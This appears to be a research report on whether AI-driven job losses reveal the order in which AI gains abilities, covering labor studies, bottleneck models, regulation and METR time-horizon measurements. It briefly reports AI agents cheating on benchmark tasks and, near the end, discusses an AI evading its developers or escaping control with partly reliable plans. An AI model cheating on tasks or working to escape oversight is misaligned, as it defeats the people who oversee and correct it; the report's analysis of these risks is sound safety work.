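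Remote work is another possible cause of the decline, because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline after excluding such jobs. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation, their estimate for young workers shrank by up to half. Remote work could account for part of the decline, but neither result supports it as the whole explanation.

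### Call centers around the world

Call centers are a useful test because their work is similar in many countries. If AI is replacing customer service staff, call center employment should fall worldwide, but if American companies are only moving the jobs abroad, it should rise in other countries.

Worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and had not done so in any earlier quarter since the data began in 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

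But in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, to reach 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures cover more than call centers, so they don't directly contradict Revelio Labs, but they make it likely that some of the American decline is due to offshoring.

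AI may even be encouraging the offshoring. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labor across countries more easily when AI helps with language. In that case, an American customer service job could disappear because of AI even though a person abroad still does the work. Someone who looks only at US employment would mistake this for automation.

### Why the studies disagree

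The main results look contradictory until one compares whom each study covers, and when:

| Study | Workers | Period | Exposure score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levanon | All ages, white-collar groups | 2023–25 | Felten; Eloundou | No clear relationship with job growth |
| Broady and colleagues | All ages, 70 occupations | 2019–24 | Frey and Osborne; Copilot | Low-risk jobs did best; high-Copilot jobs grew |
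| Dominski and colleagues | All ages | 2023–26 | Rise in exposure | No significant change in employment |
| Dominski and colleagues | Under 30 | 2023–26 | Rise in exposure | About 8% fewer workers per standard deviation |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22–25 | Late 2022 to mid-2026 | Existing exposure scores | 19% behind less exposed jobs |
| Frank and colleagues | People claiming unemployment benefits | 2015–25 | Share of tasks AI could affect | Risk rose from early 2022 |

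Age explains much of the difference. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so an 8% fall among them reduces the total by about 2%. Dominski and colleagues estimate almost exactly that change for all workers, but it is too small for their data to distinguish from zero. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment among young workers.

The choice of starting date can reverse the result. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares employment in 2017–19 with employment in 2023–26. Employment grew by about 9% at the high end of its exposure scale and fell by about 3% at the low end. Much of that growth could have happened before companies used generative AI, so it isn't evidence that AI protects exposed jobs.

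The result also depends on the choice of score. Michelle Yin got opposite results when she used different AI models' ratings. Measuring actual use doesn't remove the uncertainty. Edlich and Slok ranked 321 occupations by their use of Claude in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) and found no effect on employment up to 2025, but real wage growth was slower in the occupations that used it most. Firms may be slowing pay growth before they cut jobs, and a signal based only on employment would miss that.

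How a study weights occupations determines which ones affect its result most. In the Chicago Fed's risk averages, the occupation "models" counts as much as "customer service representatives." Dominski and colleagues weight occupations by employment, so customer service can account for a large part of their result. Weighting by employment makes sense for measuring harm to workers, but it can be misleading as an early warning, because a small occupation such as mathematician may reveal more about AI than a large one.

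The comparison groups also differ. Levanon compares white-collar groups with one another, while the studies of young workers compare exposed jobs with all kinds of work, including nursing and food service. A score that only separates desk jobs from manual and care work could therefore match the results of those studies but not Levanon's.

### Which parts of the predicted order held

The broadest prediction was that employment would weaken in desk jobs before it did in manual and care jobs. This has held for young workers since 2023, but not for the workforce as a whole.

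Among desk jobs, the prediction that clerical work would go first has been the most accurate. The old routine-task score, which ranked clerks well ahead of managers, came close to what Levanon found. According to the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work*, official projections for 2023–33 also showed clerical jobs shrinking while AI-exposed professions such as accounting and engineering grew. Neither forecast required much insight into AI, since many clerical jobs had been declining for decades. Customer service is a more impressive case because it was still growing in 2019.

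The scores built for modern AI have predicted employment least well in the professions. Lawyers and managers rank high on the Felten score, but their employment grew faster than average in 2023–25, as did that of engineers and life scientists. Frey and Osborne's order was wrong about several manual jobs it had put near the front, including cement masons, whose employment grew by 5% despite an estimated 94% probability of automation.

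The exposure scores were partly right about translators, whose employment fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024. This fits the earlier evidence that machine translation had reduced spending on their work. The true loss is uncertain because the survey misses freelancers.

The employment order differs most from the capability and use orders in its placement of software. Both of those orders put software near the front, but the number of software developers was still growing in 2025, and computer jobs accounted for almost none of the fall in young workers in the household survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline among developers aged 22 to 25 in payroll records, which an observer who tracked only the occupation's total employment would have missed.

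## Why jobs are not lost in the order that AI becomes able to do them

Software development was among the first kinds of work that AI became able to do and that people used it for, but it has not been among the first to lose jobs. Such gaps can come from the job itself, the market for what it produces, the law, or what AI companies chose to build first.

### Jobs that can be specified and checked

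Levanon's explanation is codifiability, meaning that employers can hand work to AI more easily if they can write down what they want and check the result with little effort. In the US government's classification, computer programmers write code to a specification that someone else designed, while software developers design the software. The same AI can write code for both, which leaves programmers with little to do, but developers still have to work out what the software should do. That could explain why employment has fallen among programmers but not among developers.

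Similarly, if AI could do the same share of a records clerk's tasks and an operations manager's, little would be left of the clerk's job, but the manager would still have to coordinate people, persuade them and answer for the results. Exposure scores mostly leave out accountability because it comes with a position and isn't on the task list.

Work can be codifiable without being routine. Translation, for example, takes skill and doesn't follow fixed rules, but a client can specify what to translate and have someone check the result.

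This explanation is weak because people mostly apply it after the fact. Secretaries seem to have codifiable jobs, but their employment has held up recently. Levanon suggests that earlier office software had already taken over the codifiable part, and concedes that this is hindsight. To test the explanation fairly, someone would need to rate the codifiability of every occupation before the employment data arrive, as researchers already do for exposure.

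If codifiability explains the order, the first job losses are weak evidence of dangerous abilities. They would show that AI can follow a specification when somebody checks its work. A fall in the number of operations managers would be much stronger evidence that AI can pursue a vague goal without close supervision.

### Essential tasks that AI cannot do

The space shuttle Challenger was lost because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993. If a product needs many steps and each has to go well, one bad step can ruin the whole, so output depends on the qualities of the steps multiplied together. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to the tasks within a job:

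output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

People do a task better when they spend more time on it, while a machine's quality is fixed. Suppose a job has four essential tasks, each hour a worker spends on a task adds one point of quality, and output is the product of the four quality scores. In an eight-hour day, the worker spends two hours on each task, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. AI then takes over three of the tasks at the same quality. The worker spends all eight hours on the fourth, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64.

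This job's exposure score would be 75%, but the worker has become more valuable to the employer. Output would rise even if AI did the three tasks somewhat worse than the worker had, as long as the quality of its work was above about 1.26.

Now suppose AI learns the fourth task, at quality 2. It can then do the whole job to the original standard, but replacing the worker would cut output from 64 to 16. It would take four copies of the AI to produce 64, so the worker may still keep the job, depending on what AI costs.

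When such a job does go, it may go suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, describes a system that costs $10 million and automates one task. A firm has far more reason to buy it if that is the last task people still do than if 19 others remain, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. One reader of the essay concluded that workers in such jobs will become more and more valuable and then abruptly lose that value.

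The essay also argues that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest. Long-haul truck drivers mostly drive, so AI that drives reliably could replace them. Management consultants score higher on exposure, but they also have to win over clients and coordinate teams.

The model applies only if the tasks depend on one another and the freed time improves the rest of the work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans points out that if 90% of lawyers' work were automated, they might instead have less to do, so firms would need fewer of them.

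Whether a job gains or loses workers also depends on which of its tasks AI takes over. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that this changes the expertise the job requires. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise as employment falls. If it takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify, and employment can rise as wages fall. This makes job losses harder to use as a warning signal, because the job in which AI has shown the more impressive ability could be the one that gains workers.

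### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, provide some of the best evidence that human bottlenecks limit what AI adds. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves:

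| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so we can't tell from it whether overall demand for software has grown.

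Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In their model, if people's effort at the next stage stays fixed, even unlimited code can raise that stage's output by only a certain factor:

maximum gain = (1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ were 0.5, an invented figure, the maximum gain would be a factor of 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so free and unlimited code would add only 26% to output.

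The second study shows what a company can do about such a bottleneck. In June 2025, a software company set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which other developers normally review) per engineer within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of its developers and found that the monthly average rose from 21 to 44 by April 2026. They attribute between a 1.5-fold increase and the entire doubling to AI.

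Reviewers could not keep up, because each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They counted pull requests, not finished products, so the study doesn't show how much more useful software the company made.

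A company can remove a human bottleneck by checking work less, even if AI has gained no new ability. An observer who saw reviewers lose their jobs would need to know whether AI had become good at reviewing or the company had lowered its standards.

### Demand that grows as costs fall

If AI makes output cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment does not fall. The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity they buy for each 1% fall in price.

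Suppose 100 people design websites, AI doubles what each can produce, and their firm passes all the savings on to customers. If wages are the firm's only cost, the price halves. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by a quarter. With a constant elasticity, the number of workers needed is

100 × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity ÷ 2

| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed if wages are the whole cost | Workers needed if wages are half the cost |
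|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 77 |
| 2.5 | 283 | 103 |

With an elasticity of 1.5 and no other costs, automation raises employment by 41%. The essay on Gans and Goldfarb's model gives the usual rule that employment rises when the elasticity is above 1, but this can fail when a firm has other costs. In the last column, which includes such costs, employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 2.4.

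In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images in radiology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a Vancouver hospital where the change let radiologists read 98% more CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

### Legal responsibility and regulation

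In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. The number of active radiologists in the US has instead grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

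Insurance and regulation protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. According to Works in Progress, malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. US regulators also hold software that works without a doctor to a stricter standard, and its developers must show that it will reject any scan it can't handle.

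Law only partly explains why radiologists still have jobs. Works in Progress reports that models that beat radiologists on benchmarks could lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from other hospitals. Most of those models looked for only one condition at a time, so the figure is a poor guide to the general-purpose AI of late 2026. Reading images also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. A reader objects that the other 64% includes meals, teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't perform, so a typical radiologist probably spends more of the working day on images. Demand has also kept growing. Because so many factors have protected radiologists' jobs, the fact that they still have them is weak evidence about how well AI can read a scan.

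Regulation of driverless cars has depended more on what the cars do. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) explains that the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, which the order did not require.

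The ban on driverless cars on freeways delays the automation of driving, but regulators imposed it because the cars kept driving into construction zones, so it is evidence about what the cars can do. Correcting for regulation by assuming that AI can do whatever the law forbids would be partly right for radiology but wrong for freeway driving.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, try to build legal and safety risks into an exposure score. They had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities on whether AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. An activity whose failure could injure or kill someone scores zero for automation, and a serious risk of litigation caps the score at 0.3. Data scientists still score as highly automatable, at about 0.70, although their number has been growing quickly. Correcting for liability doesn't help predict job losses when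 growing demand sustains an occupation.

### What AI companies choose to train for

The causes above affect who loses a job once AI can do the work. AI companies' priorities matter earlier, because they influence which abilities AI gains first.

Coding is an attractive target for AI companies because a computer can run a program against tests, so a model can practice on huge numbers of problems without a person grading each one. Programmers are also numerous and well paid, and the companies can use a coding model themselves. Demirer and colleagues give a partly similar explanation, that code is highly structured and there is plenty of it to train on, but they didn't study how companies set their priorities. OpenAI chose the occupations in its GDPval test partly by their total pay, which at least suggests that the company focuses most on work worth a lot of money.

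Radiology is clearer evidence that AI's abilities depend on what data are available. Works in Progress reports that about 60% of radiology models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, though these conditions account for a minority of scans. Developers need many labeled examples, and rarer scans don't supply enough.

AI may be bad at some office jobs mainly because no company has put much effort into them, so its early success at coding doesn't prove that coding is easier than other office work. If a company changed its priorities, one of those jobs could move up the capability order within months, and neither exposure scores nor employment data could be used to predict it.

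### OpenAI's jobs transition framework

Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, tries to correct exposure scores for some of these causes. It sorts 921 US occupations using three measures:

- **exposure**, taken from the Eloundou scores;
- **human necessity**, meaning whether the law, a personal relationship or physical work requires a person;
- **demand elasticity**, estimated by asking an OpenAI model how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

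Most occupations with low exposure to AI should see less immediate change. Exposed occupations should grow if demand for their output is elastic enough. If it isn't, those that still need a person will probably be reorganized, and the rest face a higher risk of automation.

Richmond then checks the groups against records of how people use ChatGPT at work. The last column here is calculated from the two before it:

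| Group | Share of jobs | Working time exposed to AI | Working time with matching ChatGPT use | Use as a share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond takes the high use of ChatGPT in the first group, the riskiest jobs, as support for the framework. But that use mostly reflects the high exposure that put those jobs in the group. People use ChatGPT for roughly a quarter of the exposed work in every group, and for slightly more in the jobs that should grow.

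The framework in OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives weight to licensing, so it can explain why radiologists are still employed. It also lists telemarketers among the occupations at higher risk, but telemarketing employment had roughly halved before the framework was published, so this is little evidence that it can predict job losses.

Software developers are harder to classify. Richmond rates demand for their work as among the most elastic, which should put them among the jobs that grow. OpenAI's summary instead uses them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, which Richmond defines as those where demand grows too little to offset higher productivity. The framework also doesn't measure codifiability, so it can't directly explain why the number of programmers fell while the number of developers didn't.

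The prediction fails more clearly for graphic designers. Richmond also puts them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, but employment in art and design has fallen, at least in figures that leave out freelancers. One possible reason is that customers can now make designs themselves with AI, and cheaper designs create work for designers only if customers still hire a designer.

Truck drivers reveal a different gap. The exposure scores cover language models, so progress in driverless vehicles wouldn't change their place in the framework.

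OpenAI compared unemployment across these groups and found that it has risen more in some less-exposed jobs. From early 2024 to early 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.6 percentage points in the group expected to see less immediate change and by 0.3 points in each of the others. Richmond doesn't present the groups as forecasts of job losses, and concedes that the elasticities are rough estimates from a model.

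### Recovering the capability order from job losses

To infer what AI can do from job losses, an observer would have to remove the effects of other causes. Demand is the easiest to account for, because employment equals total output divided by output per worker. If the number of radiologists rose by 10% and the number of scans they read rose by 40%, for example, each radiologist would be reading about 27% more scans, which employment figures alone would not show. Radiologists can also read more scans by working longer or rushing, so the observer would need records of hours and errors too. Governments publish employment by occupation, but few occupations have public counts of their output.

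Comparing places that have the same AI but different laws can help separate the effect of the law from the limits of AI. Richmond notes that most jurisdictions require a person to certify court transcripts. If court reporters lost their jobs only where software may certify transcripts, AI could evidently do the work, and the law would be protecting the other reporters. If they kept their jobs everywhere, it would be more likely that AI lacks some ability the job requires.

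Essential tasks need the most detailed data. Gans recommends recording how workers divide their time among tasks before and after they adopt AI, and how good the remaining work is. For a warning signal, the most useful addition would be how often AI finishes a task without human correction. Companies hold most of these records. Gans and his colleagues could use one company's data only if they did not name it in the study.

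Correcting for codifiability requires ratings made in advance. An observer who only wants to recover the order in which AI gained its capabilities doesn't need to correct for AI companies' training priorities, because those priorities helped produce that order. The priorities matter when the observer uses the order to guess which capability will come next.

Employment data alone are not enough to work out the order in which AI becomes able to do different jobs. A job may survive because AI can't do it, because the law protects it or because demand has grown, and the employment figure could be the same in each case. Job losses are more informative, provided that output and quality don't fall and the work hasn't moved abroad. An observer with all the records needed to correct fully for these other factors could see directly which tasks AI completes without help, and would hardly need the employment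 figures.

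## Checking the signal for long tasks done without supervision

Long unsupervised work is the easiest of the three risk-relevant abilities to measure. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. This suggests that occupations made up of short tasks would be automated first and those made up of long tasks last, so an observer could tell how autonomous AI had become from the length of the tasks it was taking over. But that only works if AI does much worse on long tasks than on short ones. It does in METR's tests, but a large MIT study of ordinary work found that task length makes little difference.

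### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The procedure is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that took one person an hour and another four hours therefore counts as two hours. Each AI model gets six attempts at each task, with tools for running code, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated. METR then fits a curve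 of this form:

log-odds of success = k × log₁₀(h ÷ t)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 0 at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give k = 1.39 ÷ log₁₀(137 ÷ 25), or about 1.88.

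A time horizon measures how difficult a task AI can do, not how long AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Their chance of success also varies across tasks near the horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even within software, many outcomes depend on something other than a task's length.

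### From two seconds to a work week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. By then METR was running out of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

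*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. At the new pace, AI would go from work-week tasks to work-month tasks in about seven and a half months.

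The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level, because people's times on the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human timings were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "about a work week" could easily mean two days or two weeks. Cheating is also a problem, as reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to *METR Benchmarking*.

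Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Sixty thousand ratings of ordinary work

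The best evidence for a wider range of jobs comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, published by MIT FutureTech in July 2026. They started from O*NET tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. An AI model turned each task into one or more short written scenarios that contained all the information needed. For each scenario, five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

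People who had worked in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, judging them as a manager would. A 7 or higher meant the manager could use the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

The models succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and 11 of the 22 job families had no statistically significant fall.

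That last result is weaker than it sounds, because in nine of the 11 job families the ratings are too few or too scattered to rule out the average slope. Legal work, for example, had only 600 ratings. Length does seem to matter less than average for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, a family with 5,235 ratings. Still, no job family had a slope anywhere near as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data.

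They call this pattern a rising tide because AI improves on short and long tasks together. In the alternative, a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them.

### The two curves side by side

Mertens and colleagues' fitted line is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

with t in minutes. The unit is easy to check. At the median task length of 2.75 hours, minutes give a success rate of 60%, which matches the overall average, whereas hours would give 71%. At one hour, the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78 = 0.54, or a success rate of 63%.

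| Time the task takes a person | MIT line, 41 models together | METR curve for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 4% |

The 4% figure is an extrapolation well beyond what METR could measure reliably. The slopes are more comparable than the levels because the MIT line averages over many weaker models.

If a ten-hour task were a chain of ten one-hour tasks that all had to succeed, a 63% success rate on each would give only a 1% chance of finishing the whole. The MIT figure is 57%, so the long tasks in that study can't be such chains. GPT-5's 23% on METR's tasks is also far above the roughly 2% expected from a chain, perhaps because agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

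Suppose employers automate a job once AI succeeds at half of its tasks. On METR's trend, AI would reach that level on ten-hour tasks about a year after it does so on one-hour tasks, and on the MIT trend about nine months after. Both trends therefore imply that short tasks would be automated first, if everything else is equal.

The models' success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. On the MIT line, making a task a thousand times longer lowers the success rate by that much. With GPT-5's slope, making it less than three times longer would do the same. An occupation's place in the order depends heavily on how long its tasks are if METR's curve is right, but the kind of work matters much more than task length if the MIT line is right.

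The speed of the change also differs. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's and a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would go from 20% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in about 18 months, compared with seven to eight years on the MIT trend. Mertens and colleagues report a shorter doubling time than METR, at 2.7 months, but their line is so flat that each doubling of the time horizon raises success by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 14 on GPT-5's curve.

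### Whether jobs with shorter tasks come first

In the MIT results, job families with shorter average tasks tend to have higher success rates. Across the 22 families, the rank correlation between shorter tasks and higher success is 0.65, much higher than would be expected by chance.

Part of this correlation could come from the split between desk and manual jobs, because the written tasks of mechanics and care workers tend to be short. But among ten families of desk jobs, from office support to engineering, the correlation is still 0.60. A random order would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in thirty. Office and administrative tasks took an average of 3.2 hours and had a success rate of 63.9%, while architecture and engineering tasks took 21.3 hours and had a success rate of 55.1%. Based on the fitted line, length accounts for about 5 of the roughly 9 percentage points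 between them, so the rest must come from something else about the work.

The order in which jobs have declined partly fits this pattern. Clerical jobs have shrunk first, while employment has kept growing for engineers, scientists and managers, whose tasks are long. But codifiability also explains these facts, since short tasks are often easy to specify and check.

The prediction from task length fails for computing. Computing tasks averaged 20.2 hours, which would put them near the end of the order, yet software was among the first kinds of work that AI could do and that people used it for. AI companies had reasons to train models for coding regardless of how long the tasks were. The models' success rate on computing tasks in the MIT study was only 55.6%, probably in part because a 700-word answer is poorly suited to delivering software.

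### Why the slopes differ so much

Mertens and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the difference between the METR and MIT slopes. METR's tasks include very short ones that AI almost always gets right, but leaving these out only changes METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. (GPT-5's curve is steeper, at −1.88, because mixing many models together flattens the slope.) Random errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the MIT line, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

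That calculation doesn't cover a more systematic problem: the time estimate and the rating can describe different amounts of work. A worker may say that designing a leadership program takes a week, counting the meetings, drafts and revisions. But the rating is for an AI's answer to a scenario of about 150 words, which fits on two pages.

How people grade the answers may matter too. Thinking Aides' *Rising Tides*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, suggests that raters may have been tired or more charitable when they judged long tasks. A flaw in a project plan is also harder to see than an error in a two-line reply, and may not appear until somebody tries to carry out the plan. METR's automatic checks avoid that problem, but human reviewers are sometimes stricter. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half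 of the AI code changes that had passed automatic tests.

The slopes most likely differ because METR's agents have to keep working with the results of their own actions. A wrong change to a program in the first hour can ruin everything built on it. Mertens and colleagues also think the kind of task is the more important explanation, and offer a model in which the slope is steeper when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on one another.

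OpenAI's records of its own research help to test this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human intervention. If the typical task was near the middle of each range, these figures imply a slope of about −1.5. The March figures, 23% and 13%, imply about −2.3. These were real tasks that researchers wanted done, so the steep slope isn't just a product of METR's artificial tests.

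The field doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Computing tasks in the MIT study had a slope of only −0.29, close to the average for all work. So within the same broad field, success falls slowly with task length when AI writes an answer and steeply when it has to do the job. But two points per month are not much data, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Remote Labor Index is also a counterexample because success there doesn't fall with length, though its projects differ so much in kind that an effect could be hard to see.

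### Which measure is closer to dangerous autonomy

METR's measure is more relevant to loss of control. An AI that evaded its developers would have to carry out many steps that depend on one another and recover when some failed. A good single answer is weak evidence that an AI could do this. The MIT study is a better guide to how much written work AI could take over while a person still reads each answer.

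But METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and no need to consult anyone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard it expects of employees. Similarly, a line through OpenAI's October figures reaches 50% success on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes, whereas METR's tests put recent models at about a work week.

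Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This is a good reason not to read METR's number as a forecast of job automation, but it is less reassuring about danger. Delegated tasks can fail because the request was vague or because nobody could have done them, and neither problem would much hinder an AI pursuing a goal it had chosen itself.

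The required success rate could differ as well. An employer who leaves AI alone for a week needs it to succeed nearly every time, but an AI trying to escape control might only need a plan that works half the time, especially if nobody notices the failures. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and at the current pace the 80% horizon would take about nine months to grow that much. AI could therefore become able to do dangerous tasks of a given length well before an employer would trust it with work that long.

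METR's tests also provide little evidence about work whose results no one can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting designs useful. An agent left alone for weeks would often have to decide for itself whether its work was any good.

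### Marker occupations for autonomy

A fall in the number of software developers would be ambiguous evidence that AI can do long tasks without supervision. An employer could replace developers with AI without trusting it to work alone, by giving it many short pieces of work and having the remaining developers check each one. Software developers otherwise look like a natural marker, because few laws protect the job and there is plenty of data on it.

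The lack of a fall in employment has also been misleading. The longest time horizon METR measured rose about sixfold during 2025, from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the number of software developers kept growing.

Project managers would be a more demanding marker because they have to keep a plan on course for months as people fall behind and requirements change, with no automatic test of how well they are doing it. US statistics put project management specialists in business and financial operations, where the models succeeded at 55.6% of tasks in the MIT study, compared with 56.0% in management. These ratings are for written answers such as plans and reports, so they don't show that AI could run a project.

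Managerial employment has kept growing, but this is only weak evidence that AI can't do the work unsupervised, because companies may employ managers so that a person is accountable.

Both markers work better when they are defined by what the AI does alone. One version would be a developer's job in which AI maintains a live system for a month and no one approves its changes. Another would be a project in which AI assigns the work, follows up on delays and changes the plan, and the client sees only the result. Tracking these markers would mean recording the share of such assignments that AI finishes without anyone stepping in, and how that share changes with the length of the assignment.

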